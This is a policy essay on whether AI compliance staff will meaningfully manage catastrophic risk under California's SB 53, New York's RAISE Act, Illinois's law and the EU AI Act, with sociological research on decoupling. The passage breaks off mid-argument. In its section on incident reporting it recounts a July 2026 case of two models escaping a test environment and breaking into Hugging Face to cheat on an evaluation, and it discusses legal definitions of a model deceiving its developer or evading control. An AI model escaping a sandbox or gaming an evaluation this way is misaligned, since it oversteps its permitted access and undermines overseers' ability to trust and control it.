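# Will a growing AI compliance profession address catastrophic risk or decouple from it?

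## What AI compliance staff do, what counts as catastrophic risk, and where the law joins them

AI compliance is the work of meeting the legal duties that come with building or using artificial intelligence, and of showing that they have been met. Most of it deals with familiar harms, such as a hiring tool that screens out qualified women or a chatbot that leaks customer records, but some of it now deals with disasters. In September 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires the largest companies that train the most powerful AI models to write, publish and follow a document describing how they manage the risk of mass casualties. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy much of its wording, and the European Union imposes its own duties on the same companies.

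Companies tend to assign duties like these to a compliance function, meaning the staff, procedures and documents they use to meet legal duties and show that they have done so. It is unclear whether this lowers the risk. Compliance work may change which models a company releases, when it releases them, and with what protections. It may instead produce documents that satisfy a regulator while engineers and executives make the same decisions they would have made anyway. The result could also fall in between, with compliance staff addressing dangers that resemble their older work, such as the theft of files, and neglecting less familiar ones.

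### Who does the work

An AI governance professional applies laws, standards and internal policy to a company's AI, usually after some years in privacy, law, audit or security. Most work at companies that use AI rather than build it from scratch. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), includes case studies of seven employers, and the one on Boston Consulting Group gives a fair idea of the job. Staff there log every internal and client project in a single tool, outline its risks before it starts and carry out a full impact assessment once it goes ahead. A council of senior executives reviews the high-risk cases. Other companies start more modestly, by adding questions about AI to their existing privacy assessment form. In both cases, staff assess a particular use of AI, including whose data goes in, what decision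 comes out and who could complain. They can rarely test whether the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent, so they mostly have to leave that question to the model's maker.

Legal and compliance staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have a different list of tasks. The law firm Latham & Watkins' client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests measures these companies should have in place, including a chief AI safety officer or equivalent, board-level oversight of catastrophic risk, written procedures for escalating incidents, and periodic internal checks that the company is following its own published framework. Compliance staff at banks and pharmaceutical companies use the same kinds of tools.

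Safety staff at frontier developers are the researchers and engineers who test models for dangerous abilities and build safeguards. Legal staff then summarise the safety staff's findings for publication. A lawyer can confirm that a test took place and that the public summary matches the internal one, but judging whether the test would have caught a dangerous ability takes someone who knows how models behave under testing. That person usually works in a different department under a different manager.

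### How large the profession is

The available workforce figures describe governance professionals and come mainly from the IAPP, which surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. In the survey report, Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025) found that 77% of respondents' organisations were working on AI governance, including 30% of those not yet using AI. Only 10 of 671 respondents (1.5%) expected to need no additional staff in the following twelve months.

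The rest of the survey shows little sign of a hiring boom. In IAPP's summary of the results, 98% of organisations expected to need more people, but only 8% were recruiting. On average they expected to need to "task" 9.8 people with AI governance, which they could do without hiring anyone. Most teams were small, and IAPP saw no sign that they would grow much in 2025. Only 18% of respondents thought their AI governance budget was sufficient for its obligations and goals, while 64% thought it was too small. When asked what made it hard to report on AI governance, 61% named the lack of tangible metrics.

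Organisations usually assign the work to an existing department. Privacy has primary responsibility in 22% of organisations, legal and compliance in another 22%, IT in 17%, data governance in 10%, ethics and compliance in 6% and security in 5%. An earlier IAPP survey found that 57% of privacy functions had acquired extra responsibility for AI governance. The figure in the 2024 survey was also 57%, but it included functions that only expected to acquire that responsibility. Both figures are shares of privacy functions, not growth rates, and together they suggest that much of the reassignment had happened by 2024.

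Pay is better documented. *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) gives median earnings of $151,800 for respondents who worked only in AI governance, $123,000 for those who worked only in privacy, and $169,700 for those who did both. The median for technical AI governance roles in the technology sector was $221,000. These medians are not adjusted for seniority or country, which could explain part of the gaps.

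The IAPP sells a professional certification in AI governance, and Credo AI, its partner on the profession report, sells AI governance software. Both gain if employers believe the field is large and short of qualified people. The salary survey went to the IAPP's own community, and at least 77% of respondents held one of its certificates. The profession report also quotes a certificate holder praising the credential as an advantage in recruitment. The separate figure of 77% of organisations "working on AI governance" is therefore probably too high for companies in general. The findings about small teams and small budgets are more credible, if only because they do less to help sales.

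Privacy departments, which are the most likely to inherit AI compliance work, appear to be shrinking. ISACA, an association for technology audit and security professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy practitioners for its *State of Privacy 2026* report and found a median privacy team of five people, down from eight a year earlier. Half expected their budget to fall in the next twelve months, and 22% expected it to rise. ISACA sells a privacy credential too, and some of the drop could reflect a change in who answered the survey. If teams are in fact shrinking, they are taking on AI work with fewer people to do it.

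The 2024 survey also predates SB 53 by more than a year, so hardly any of its respondents can have been preparing for a law on mass casualties. They were preparing for rules on privacy, discrimination and product safety.

### What the law counts as catastrophic

SB 53 contains a definition that the later state laws repeat almost word for word. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

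- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find in similar form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

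The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly across many small events, however large the total. The definition also has no higher tiers, so an accident that seriously injures 51 people falls in the same legal category as one that ends human civilisation. A developer may set graded thresholds within that category but does not have to. The third item on the list covers loss of control, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This item is the least familiar to people trained in privacy or audit.

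A frontier model here is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Few companies qualify. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above the compute threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Outsiders can only estimate training compute, so the true number may differ. From January 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

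### What SB 53 obliges a developer to do

SB 53 mainly requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing its approach to ten matters listed in the AGORA text. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the protections that apply once a model crosses one, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the risks from using models inside the company. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these, so the developer chooses its own thresholds and protections, which it must then legally comply with.

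A developer may also lawfully weaken a commitment in its framework. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification.

Before or when it launches a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from its internal use of its models. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

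A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people face imminent death or serious injury. Deciding what qualifies is the difficult part. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: stolen or altered weights that lead to injury, a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control that injures someone. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

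An incident in July 2026 shows why that wording matters. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. On a plain reading of SB 53, an escape that hurts nobody and does limited damage is reportable only if it meets every part of the fourth description. Someone in the company has to decide whether the models deceived their developer or got past its controls without deception, and whether the test was designed to elicit such conduct. These are legal judgements that depend on technical facts only safety staff can supply. In August OpenAI asked California to go further and require developers to monitor models for such behaviour during training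 and evaluation.

SB 53 also protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This plainly includes safety staff and probably some compliance staff. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

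A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow its own framework, report an incident or publish a required document, or if it makes a forbidden statement. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and how well a penalty of that size deters violations depends on enforcement.

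### What New York, Illinois and the European Union add

New York's governor signed the final version of its law on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Both laws use California's definition of catastrophic risk and its list of ten framework topics.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (Safety Measures Act) |
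|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Developer files a disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly third-party audit | No | No | Yes |
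| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's law in small ways that matter to whoever drafts the framework. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. The 72-hour period starts when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot easily delay the start by prolonging its own investigation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will administer the act. Legislators removed whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft, which CSIS called a missed opportunity.

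The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires an annual audit of large developers by an independent third party. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. No other US state requires this.

The European duties are broader. Under the EU's AI Act, the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the EU's AI Office can designate smaller models as well. The act is vague on how to do this, so a voluntary Code of Practice provides the detail for companies that sign it. Its safety and security chapter covers what SB 53 covers and more. According to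 CSIS, signatories must also consider large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. They must use outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts. They must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and lesser harms to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen.

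In July 2026 the EU delayed several of the AI Act's other deadlines through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the regulation allows more time for high-risk systems, adds some prohibitions, and clarifies and simplifies parts of the Act. It did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since 2 August 2025.

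The regulation postponed the part of the act that most governance professionals had been preparing for. Rules on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review reported. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA. Two other sets of rules start on 2 December 2026. One is a duty on providers to mark AI-generated content, which was also postponed. The other is a new ban, described in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The changes give a bank's governance team sixteen more months for its largest European task, but don't delay the main task facing a frontier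 developer's legal staff.

### Decoupling, recoupling and jurisdiction

Sociologists who study organisations have terms for the gap between a company's formal rules and what those rules achieve, and one hypothetical case can illustrate them all. Suppose a developer's policy requires an outside laboratory to test every new model's ability to help with biological weapons before the model is released.

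**Policy-practice decoupling** occurs when a company adopts a policy and does not carry it out. For example, a rival announces a launch, and the developer ships its own model the same week, before the laboratory has tested it. The test takes place a month later or never, while the policy stays on the website.

Now suppose that the developer always commissions the test and never releases early, but the laboratory gets four days, works from a question set that has been public for years, and has nobody on staff who has handled a pathogen. Every record is in order, but the test would have missed the danger. This is **means-ends decoupling**, in which a company carries out its policy faithfully but the policy does little for its intended goal. It is much harder to see from outside, and people inside may sincerely believe they are managing the risk. Both cases can amount to **symbolic compliance**,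 in which structures or documents signal obedience to the law without changing conduct or outcomes.

SB 53 treats skipping an outside test much more severely than running a weak one. If a developer promises an outside test in its published framework and then skips it, it has violated that framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. A developer that runs a weak test has probably complied as long as it describes the test honestly, because the law sets no standard for how good the test must be.

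The legal force of a promise to use an outside test also depends on which document contains it. A developer may keep both a **safety framework**, its own policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them, and a **compliance framework**, which it publishes to satisfy the law. If only the safety framework mentions the outside test, skipping the test does not break the statutory duty to follow the compliance framework, though a misleading public statement about the test could still be unlawful.

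A policy that had been only formal sometimes begins to govern practice, a process called **recoupling**. For example, the head of compliance might begin to refuse sign-off until the laboratory's report has arrived, and after two postponed launches the product teams start to plan around the test. Recoupling gets skipped tests run, but it does not improve weak ones, since a company can reorganise its whole release calendar around a test that finds nothing.

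Somebody also has to decide whether the laboratory's work was good enough. A lawyer may ask whether a qualified third party ran the test and whether the file would hold up in an investigation. A biosecurity researcher will ask whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the dangerous ability, and a security engineer may care most about whether the laboratory could leak the model. Sociologists use **jurisdiction** to mean an occupation's accepted claim to diagnose and treat a given kind of problem. When the three disagree, the one the executives turn to has jurisdiction over the test, and therefore a large say in whether the model is released.

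## The case that compliance will separate from catastrophic risk

The most pessimistic view of AI compliance is that the function will grow, hire capable people, pass its inspections and leave the chance of a catastrophe roughly where it was. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. The view draws on about fifty years of research into how organisations respond to outside demands, and as a causal chain it runs like this:

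1. A law requires developers to manage catastrophic risk but leaves them to work out how.
2. Developers need regulators, customers and investors to regard them as responsible, so they adopt what responsible companies have, such as a published framework, a chief safety officer and a board committee.
3. Letting these structures decide when a model ships would cost time and money, so executives keep them at a distance from that decision.
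4. Outsiders cannot see whether the structures lower the risk. They can see whether the structures exist, and they judge the company on that.
5. Compliance staff put their effort into whatever outsiders judge, and the profession comes to define good work the same way.

### Why organisations keep their rules away from their work

The idea that companies adopt structures to look responsible comes from *Institutionalized Organizations*, a theoretical article by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) that grew out of their research on schools. They argued that many organisations have departments, job titles and written procedures because other people expect them, whereas the usual explanation at the time was that these coordinate work efficiently. Having the expected offices and programmes makes an organisation look proper, which brings in money and protects it from accusations of negligence,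 whether or not the offices do anything useful.

But the expected structures often interfere with the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, and an organisation that inspected itself closely would document its own failures. So managers delegate to professionals, avoid close inspection, and count activity instead of results. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and schools produce students rather than learning. A "logic of confidence" holds such an organisation together, with everyone assuming that everyone else is doing the job properly.

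Meyer and Rowan insisted that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent". People in decoupled organisations often work hard behind the scenes to make things run. They also argued that hiring professionals, whom society controls partly through licences, certificates and schooling, helps an organisation avoid inspection, because checking a professional's work implies distrust. If they are right, a certified AI governance team could make people less likely to ask whether the bioweapons test works.

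They did not expect this to happen everywhere. Customers and governments can inspect a car, so a carmaker cannot stray very far from its stated procedures. A school can stray further, because few people can say exactly what a good graduate should be able to do. An organisation's position can also shift, since the people around it can change how they define and check its product. The article supported all of this only by argument, and it offered propositions for others to test.

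### Firms that announced plans and did not carry them out

James Westphal and Edward Zajac, two American management scholars, tested the idea on a subject where the gap between policy and practice can be measured. In the 1980s, investors pressed large US companies to make executives more accountable to shareholders. Many companies responded with long-term incentive plans, which tie executives' pay to several years of performance, or with share buybacks, in which a company returns cash to shareholders by buying its own stock. A company could announce either one without carrying it out.

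Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, followed more than 400 corporations over ten years and found that the companies never used 52% of the executive incentive plans they adopted. Share prices rose after a company announced a plan, whether or not it used the plan, and rose further when it explained the plan as a way to align executives with shareholders. Companies that had adopted a plan, even an unused one, were also less likely to make changes that would have weakened the chief executive, such as appointing a separate chair. This may be the most worrying of the three results for AI, because it suggests that an unused structure can relieve the pressure that would have produced a working one.

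*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) covers share buyback plans at 412 large and medium-sized companies. The companies adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In each year that a plan was open, companies bought an average of about 9% of the shares they could have bought. Under earlier plans, they had left an average of 57% of the authorised shares unbought.

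Companies followed through less on the stock buybacks they announced when the chief executive had power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured that power by whether the chief executive had served longer than the directors, had arrived before many of them, also chaired the board, and faced directors who owned little stock. Companies also bought back less stock if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left buyback plans unfinished, or if the companies themselves had adopted incentive plans and not used them. Executives seem to have learned from experience and from each other that nobody would punish them for failing to follow through.

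These effects were statistically reliable but small. A one-step rise in the index of chief executive power, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with a drop of about 0.4 percentage points in yearly purchases, which averaged 9%. Purchases were 2 points lower at companies whose contacts had bought nothing than at those whose contacts had completed their buybacks. Companies can also have innocent reasons to leave a buyback unfinished, such as a better use for the cash. The Illinois News Bureau reported on a later study of more than 7,600 programmes, in which companies in financial distress were less likely to follow through. This could be because their promises were empty or because they ran out of money.

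*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) found that companies that adopted these plans early were more likely to use them, while later adopters may have adopted them mainly for appearance. By analogy, a developer that wrote a safety framework before any law required one may take it more seriously than a developer that wrote its first in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect.

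Disclosure appears to narrow this kind of gap. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to report their buybacks every quarter. Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, compared 365 buybacks announced that year with the results of two studies from before the rule, and found that companies completed a substantially larger share of their announced buybacks under the rule. Other things may have differed between the periods, but companies plausibly keep more of their promises when outsiders can check. SB 53's publication duties could likewise make companies more likely to complete the safety tests they promise. However, completing a test is only a means to safety, whereas investors wanted the buybacks themselves.

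### How companies' own structures become the legal standard

Regulators and courts may not notice when a developer's test is weak. The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent decades studying why they often miss weak compliance measures in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out what employers had to do to comply. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes how employers responded to that vagueness.

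Employers first created visible signs of attention to the law, such as equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal discipline policies. These spread from company to company until they looked like normal good management. Many had little effect, and employers often gave the new offices no authority to change anything. Managers also described the problem in terms they found easier to handle, so racism could be treated as a personality conflict or poor communication.

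Employment lawyers then told their clients that the structures would protect them from liability, and made the same argument in court. Some employees and their lawyers came to believe it too, or concluded that a company with the right procedures would be too expensive to sue. Most federal judges had led organisations or represented large ones before joining the bench. They began to treat the structures as evidence that no discrimination had taken place, without asking whether the structures worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates supply much of its content.

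The evidence for the last step comes from a representative sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from the 35 years after the Act. In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures. They deferred most in cases that depended on an employer's intent, which nobody can observe directly. Krieger and colleagues then found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge deferred. The pattern was stronger among liberal judges, so sympathy for business is a poor explanation. Some of the pattern could still be due to judges who had already decided for the employer and cited its policies as a convenient reason.

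Some structures did help. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that employers' agreements with the government raised the number of women and minority managers when the agreements set goals and timetables that the employer had to answer for. Diversity training and evaluations mostly did little.

SB 53 shortens the process Edelman described. Employers had to persuade judges that having a grievance procedure was good evidence of obeying the Civil Rights Act, but a developer does not have to persuade anyone that having a framework counts, because the statute requires one and penalises the developer for breaking it. It is still unsettled how good the framework must be, and on that question the process could work much as it did in employment law. Only a handful of companies train models above the legal threshold. If most of them adopt similar tests and thresholds of their own, a regulator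 will find it awkward to call the industry's normal practice inadequate, and a judge in a negligence suit may take it as evidence of reasonable care.

### Audits of procedure and plans for unfamiliar disasters

Outside auditors could in principle break this circle by examining the work itself. *The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting professor Michael Power, gives reasons to doubt that they will. It describes how auditing spread rapidly through British public services and companies in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors can seldom judge surgery or teaching directly, so they examine the system by which the hospital or university checks itself. The hospital or university responds by building systems that produce evidence auditors can examine.

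Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. An organisation may create a special unit to deal with auditors and keep them away from everyone else. Or the audit may reshape the work, so that professionals spend their time on whatever leaves a record. At an AI developer, safety researchers would then document a standard test when they could have been looking for dangers that no standard test covers. Safety would get worse even though practice had changed to match policy.

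Illinois's audit requirement resembles what Power described. An auditor could confirm that a developer has complied and has sound internal controls without judging whether its tests can detect a dangerous model. Only the question of whether senior staff have real authority requires more than checking paperwork. Power's book is an interpretation supported by cases, and it does not measure how often audits do more harm than good.

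The sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody knew how to manage. *Mission Improbable* (1999) covers the oil industry's plans for a very large spill in Alaska, the evacuation plan for the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, and the US government's plans to protect civilians in a nuclear war. In its Alaskan plans, the oil industry promised a far better clean-up than it managed when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989.

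Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents". Planners with relevant experience can write a useful plan, but those without it tend to treat the new danger as a larger version of some familiar event. Their plan can still persuade the public that experts have the danger under control, and so help a risky project go ahead. The plan may then add to the risk, because the project might have stopped without it.

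A compliance officer who comes from privacy knows to respond to a data breach by isolating the affected system, establishing what was lost and notifying the authorities by the deadline. That is a reasonable template for the theft of a model's weights. The officer would probably use it for loss of control too, but there it may be a fantasy, since nobody knows whether a company could isolate a model that was skilled at avoiding isolation. Clarke's argument does allow for plans to improve with experience. An incident such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, gives planners real evidence to work from, provided they learn the details.

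### Privacy and AI ethics staff inside technology companies

Many of the people who now do AI governance come from privacy departments, so the record of those departments in technology companies is the closest precedent. For *Industry Unbound* (2021), the legal scholar Ari Waldman interviewed and observed privacy staff and engineers at such companies. Most of the privacy staff believed in their work, but designers consulted them late or not at all, and engineers tended to reduce privacy to things they already knew how to build, such as encryption. Assessments that lawmakers meant to prompt thought became forms to fill in. Waldman concluded that Edelman's account of employment law also fits privacy, although Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who interviewed leading privacy officers, viewed the profession much more favourably.

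For AI itself, the broadest evidence is an August 2026 literature review by Deng, Balayn and colleagues, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who do "responsible AI" work in companies, which includes work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. The team started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found no new papers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review therefore mostly records what practitioners told researchers, and it contains little direct evidence about whether their work made any system safer.

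The studies do show the field becoming a profession. Before about 2022, fairness testing usually depended on one motivated employee or followed a public embarrassment. Since 2023, researchers have found dedicated job titles, regular testing procedures, mandatory checklists, internal audits and oversight committees. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. Deng and colleagues note that older studies often described corporate AI principles as decoupled from engineers' daily work, and that recent ones report more standardised practice.

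Skill and support have not kept up. More than 120 of the papers found that people with responsible-AI duties often lacked the training to carry them out. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics measured, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. Compliance professionals in several studies felt unable to turn policy into instructions that engineers could follow, and generative AI has made this harder. More than 120 papers also mention that companies prioritized building products over this work. Responsible-AI teams were understaffed and had to fit their checks into product teams' schedules.

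Regulation did not reliably fix this. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where anti-discrimination and privacy laws already applied, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone qualified to do it. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman and Waldman in warning of "symbolic compliance", and suggest that similar dynamics "may already be emerging" in AI. But they also report that staff found the prospect of regulation one of the best arguments for persuading executives to give them money and people. That finding is hard to reconcile with the pessimistic view, unless the money went mainly into paperwork.

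*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) looks more closely at how the work gets pushed aside. It draws on interviews conducted in 2022, before any of the frontier laws existed, with 25 people, most of them current or former AI ethics workers at technology companies. The paper describes these workers as trying to change their organisations' rules from within. They had few formal powers, so they relied on persuasion. One very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product.

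Product launches were the main obstacle. Colleagues were friendly and agreed that ethics mattered, but they had launch dates to meet and often asked for a review too late to change much. Companies also rewarded staff for growth in users or revenue, which ethics work could rarely show. Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships ethics workers depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to take a personal risk. One worker left his company because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection.

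Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually free to talk. Since then, SB 53 has come to protect some of the people in that worker's position, and a promised review that used to depend on goodwill can now be a legal duty. But the pressure to launch does not depend on the law, and a frontier developer racing its rivals faces at least as much of it.

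### Whether catastrophic AI risk meets the theory's conditions

According to the research, practice is likely to diverge from policy under certain conditions: goals are vague, results are hard to observe, the organisation needs outsiders' approval, and the policy conflicts with the organisation's main work. Catastrophic AI risk meets some of these conditions better than others.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe down to the number of casualties, but it does not specify how small the chance of one has to be or which protections are enough. Developers could fill the gap with specific commitments, but the penalties discourage this. It is much easier to tell when a developer has broken a promise of "a two-week test by an outside laboratory" than a promise of "appropriate external input," so a careful lawyer will usually prefer the vaguer wording.

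Results are much harder to observe for catastrophic risk than in any of the cases above. A biased hiring tool makes thousands of decisions that a statistician can analyse, and a buyback either happens or does not. Suppose good compliance work halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 2% to 1%. The chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from about 82% to about 90%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the work had done any good.

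People can observe intermediate results, such as whether a model helps testers plan an attack or whether hired hackers can steal the weights. These results are useful to the extent that they predict the real danger. Where nobody knows how well they predict it, a company can follow its policy fully and still achieve nothing. The sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued that this means-ends decoupling has become more common because demands for transparency have made it embarrassing to ignore a policy openly. Ali and colleagues, who summarise their argument, thought AI ethics was a good candidate for this kind of decoupling, and catastrophic risk looks like an even better one.

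Frontier developers clearly need approval, since three American states and the European Union impose duties on the same few companies. They face technically skilled critics, some of them on their own staff, whereas buyback announcements go to scattered shareholders. But an expert audience may not be harder to fool. Westphal and Zajac found that companies with more stock held by pension funds and other institutions carried out less of their buyback plans. These professional investors had the resources to check whether companies followed through, but apparently did not use them.

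Work on catastrophic risk conflicts with a developer's main work only some of the time, so conflict is the condition it meets least consistently. Some safety work helps the business, since stolen weights are a commercial loss and a model that ignores instructions is a poor product. Frontier developers also employ safety researchers with the same technical skills as the people who build the models, while few of the ethics workers' employers had such staff on any scale. The conflict becomes sharp when a test result means that a finished model should not be released. The theory predicts the widest gap in that situation, so a good record on routine tests would be weak evidence against the theory.

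### Whether a company would neglect a disaster that could destroy it

Most of the evidence for the pessimistic view concerns failures that the company could tolerate. Leaving an incentive plan unused suited the executives responsible. Discrimination harms employees and applicants, and a biased model mostly harms people outside the company. A catastrophe, by contrast, could ruin the developer and kill the people who run it, so they have their own reasons to want the safeguards to work. Deng and colleagues concede part of this objection. Most of their 161 studies deal with older kinds of machine learning, and they say it is unclear whether the findings apply to the developers of large generative models. They call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and on legal and compliance staff, whom researchers have rarely studied.

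Self-interest protects the public less than it may seem to. A large developer could survive many events that meet SB 53's definition, such as an accident that caused $1 billion of damage or one that seriously injured 51 people. Shareholders also cannot lose more than the company is worth, so a disaster that costs society a hundred times that amount is no worse for them financially than one that costs exactly that amount. Executives may also believe that a less careful rival will release a similar model anyway, so that holding back would cost them revenue without saving anyone. Bank risk officers worked for firms that a large enough loss could bankrupt, so their experience is a more direct test of how much a firm's wish to survive limits the risks it takes.

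The objection is strongest against the idea that developers will write policies and ignore them, because an executive who fears a catastrophe has good reason to run the test. It is weaker against means-ends decoupling, which doesn't require bad motives. The officials who planned for nuclear war presumably wanted to survive one, but that motive was not enough to show them how to protect a city. Fear of disaster can likewise make a company try harder, but the company still has to find out whether its test works.

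Fear of disaster might also lead a company to manage the danger without involving its compliance staff. Some developers already keep a compliance document alongside their own safety policy. Executives worried about catastrophe could rely on their safety researchers and the internal policy, and leave the compliance document to the lawyers. Compliance would then separate from catastrophic risk even at a company that took the risk seriously, and the law would have little influence on how the company managed that risk.

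## The case that compliance functions gain real influence over time

Optimists about AI compliance, including some sociologists, privacy scholars and people working on AI safety, accept that many compliance functions start out with little real influence, but think they often gain it over time. A company that creates a compliance function for show still has to put someone in charge, hire capable staff and describe the function publicly. The person in charge has a reason to ask why a promised test never took place. The new staff may believe in the policy more than the executives who adopted it, and critics can quote the public statements back at the company. If the law is too vague to follow by checklist, executives also need someone to interpret it, and that person gains a say in decisions well beyond the paperwork.

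### Putting someone in charge

The best evidence for this view comes from American employment, where Edelman found judges deferring to structures that often did little. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared seven measures employers used to bring more women and black people into management. An employer could make somebody responsible for diversity by writing an affirmative action plan with yearly goals, setting up a committee drawn from several departments, or appointing full-time staff. It could try to reduce managers' bias by training them or rating them on diversity. It could also run networking and mentoring programmes to give women and black employees the contacts that white men already had.

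Large private employers must report to the federal government every year how many people they employ by race, sex and broad type of job. For the study, researchers took these reports for a random sample of workplaces and interviewed a personnel manager at each one about which measures the workplace had used and when. The final data covered 708 workplaces between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 25 years of data per workplace.

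They then compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a measure, adjusting for nationwide trends and for changes in factors such as its size, local labour force and history of lawsuits. This avoided the false effect that could arise if workplaces that had always been friendlier to women were also more likely to adopt a committee.

The table shows the average share of managers from each group just before a workplace adopted the measure, and the estimated share with the measure in place.

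| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% → 14.2% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.5% |
| Diversity committee | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
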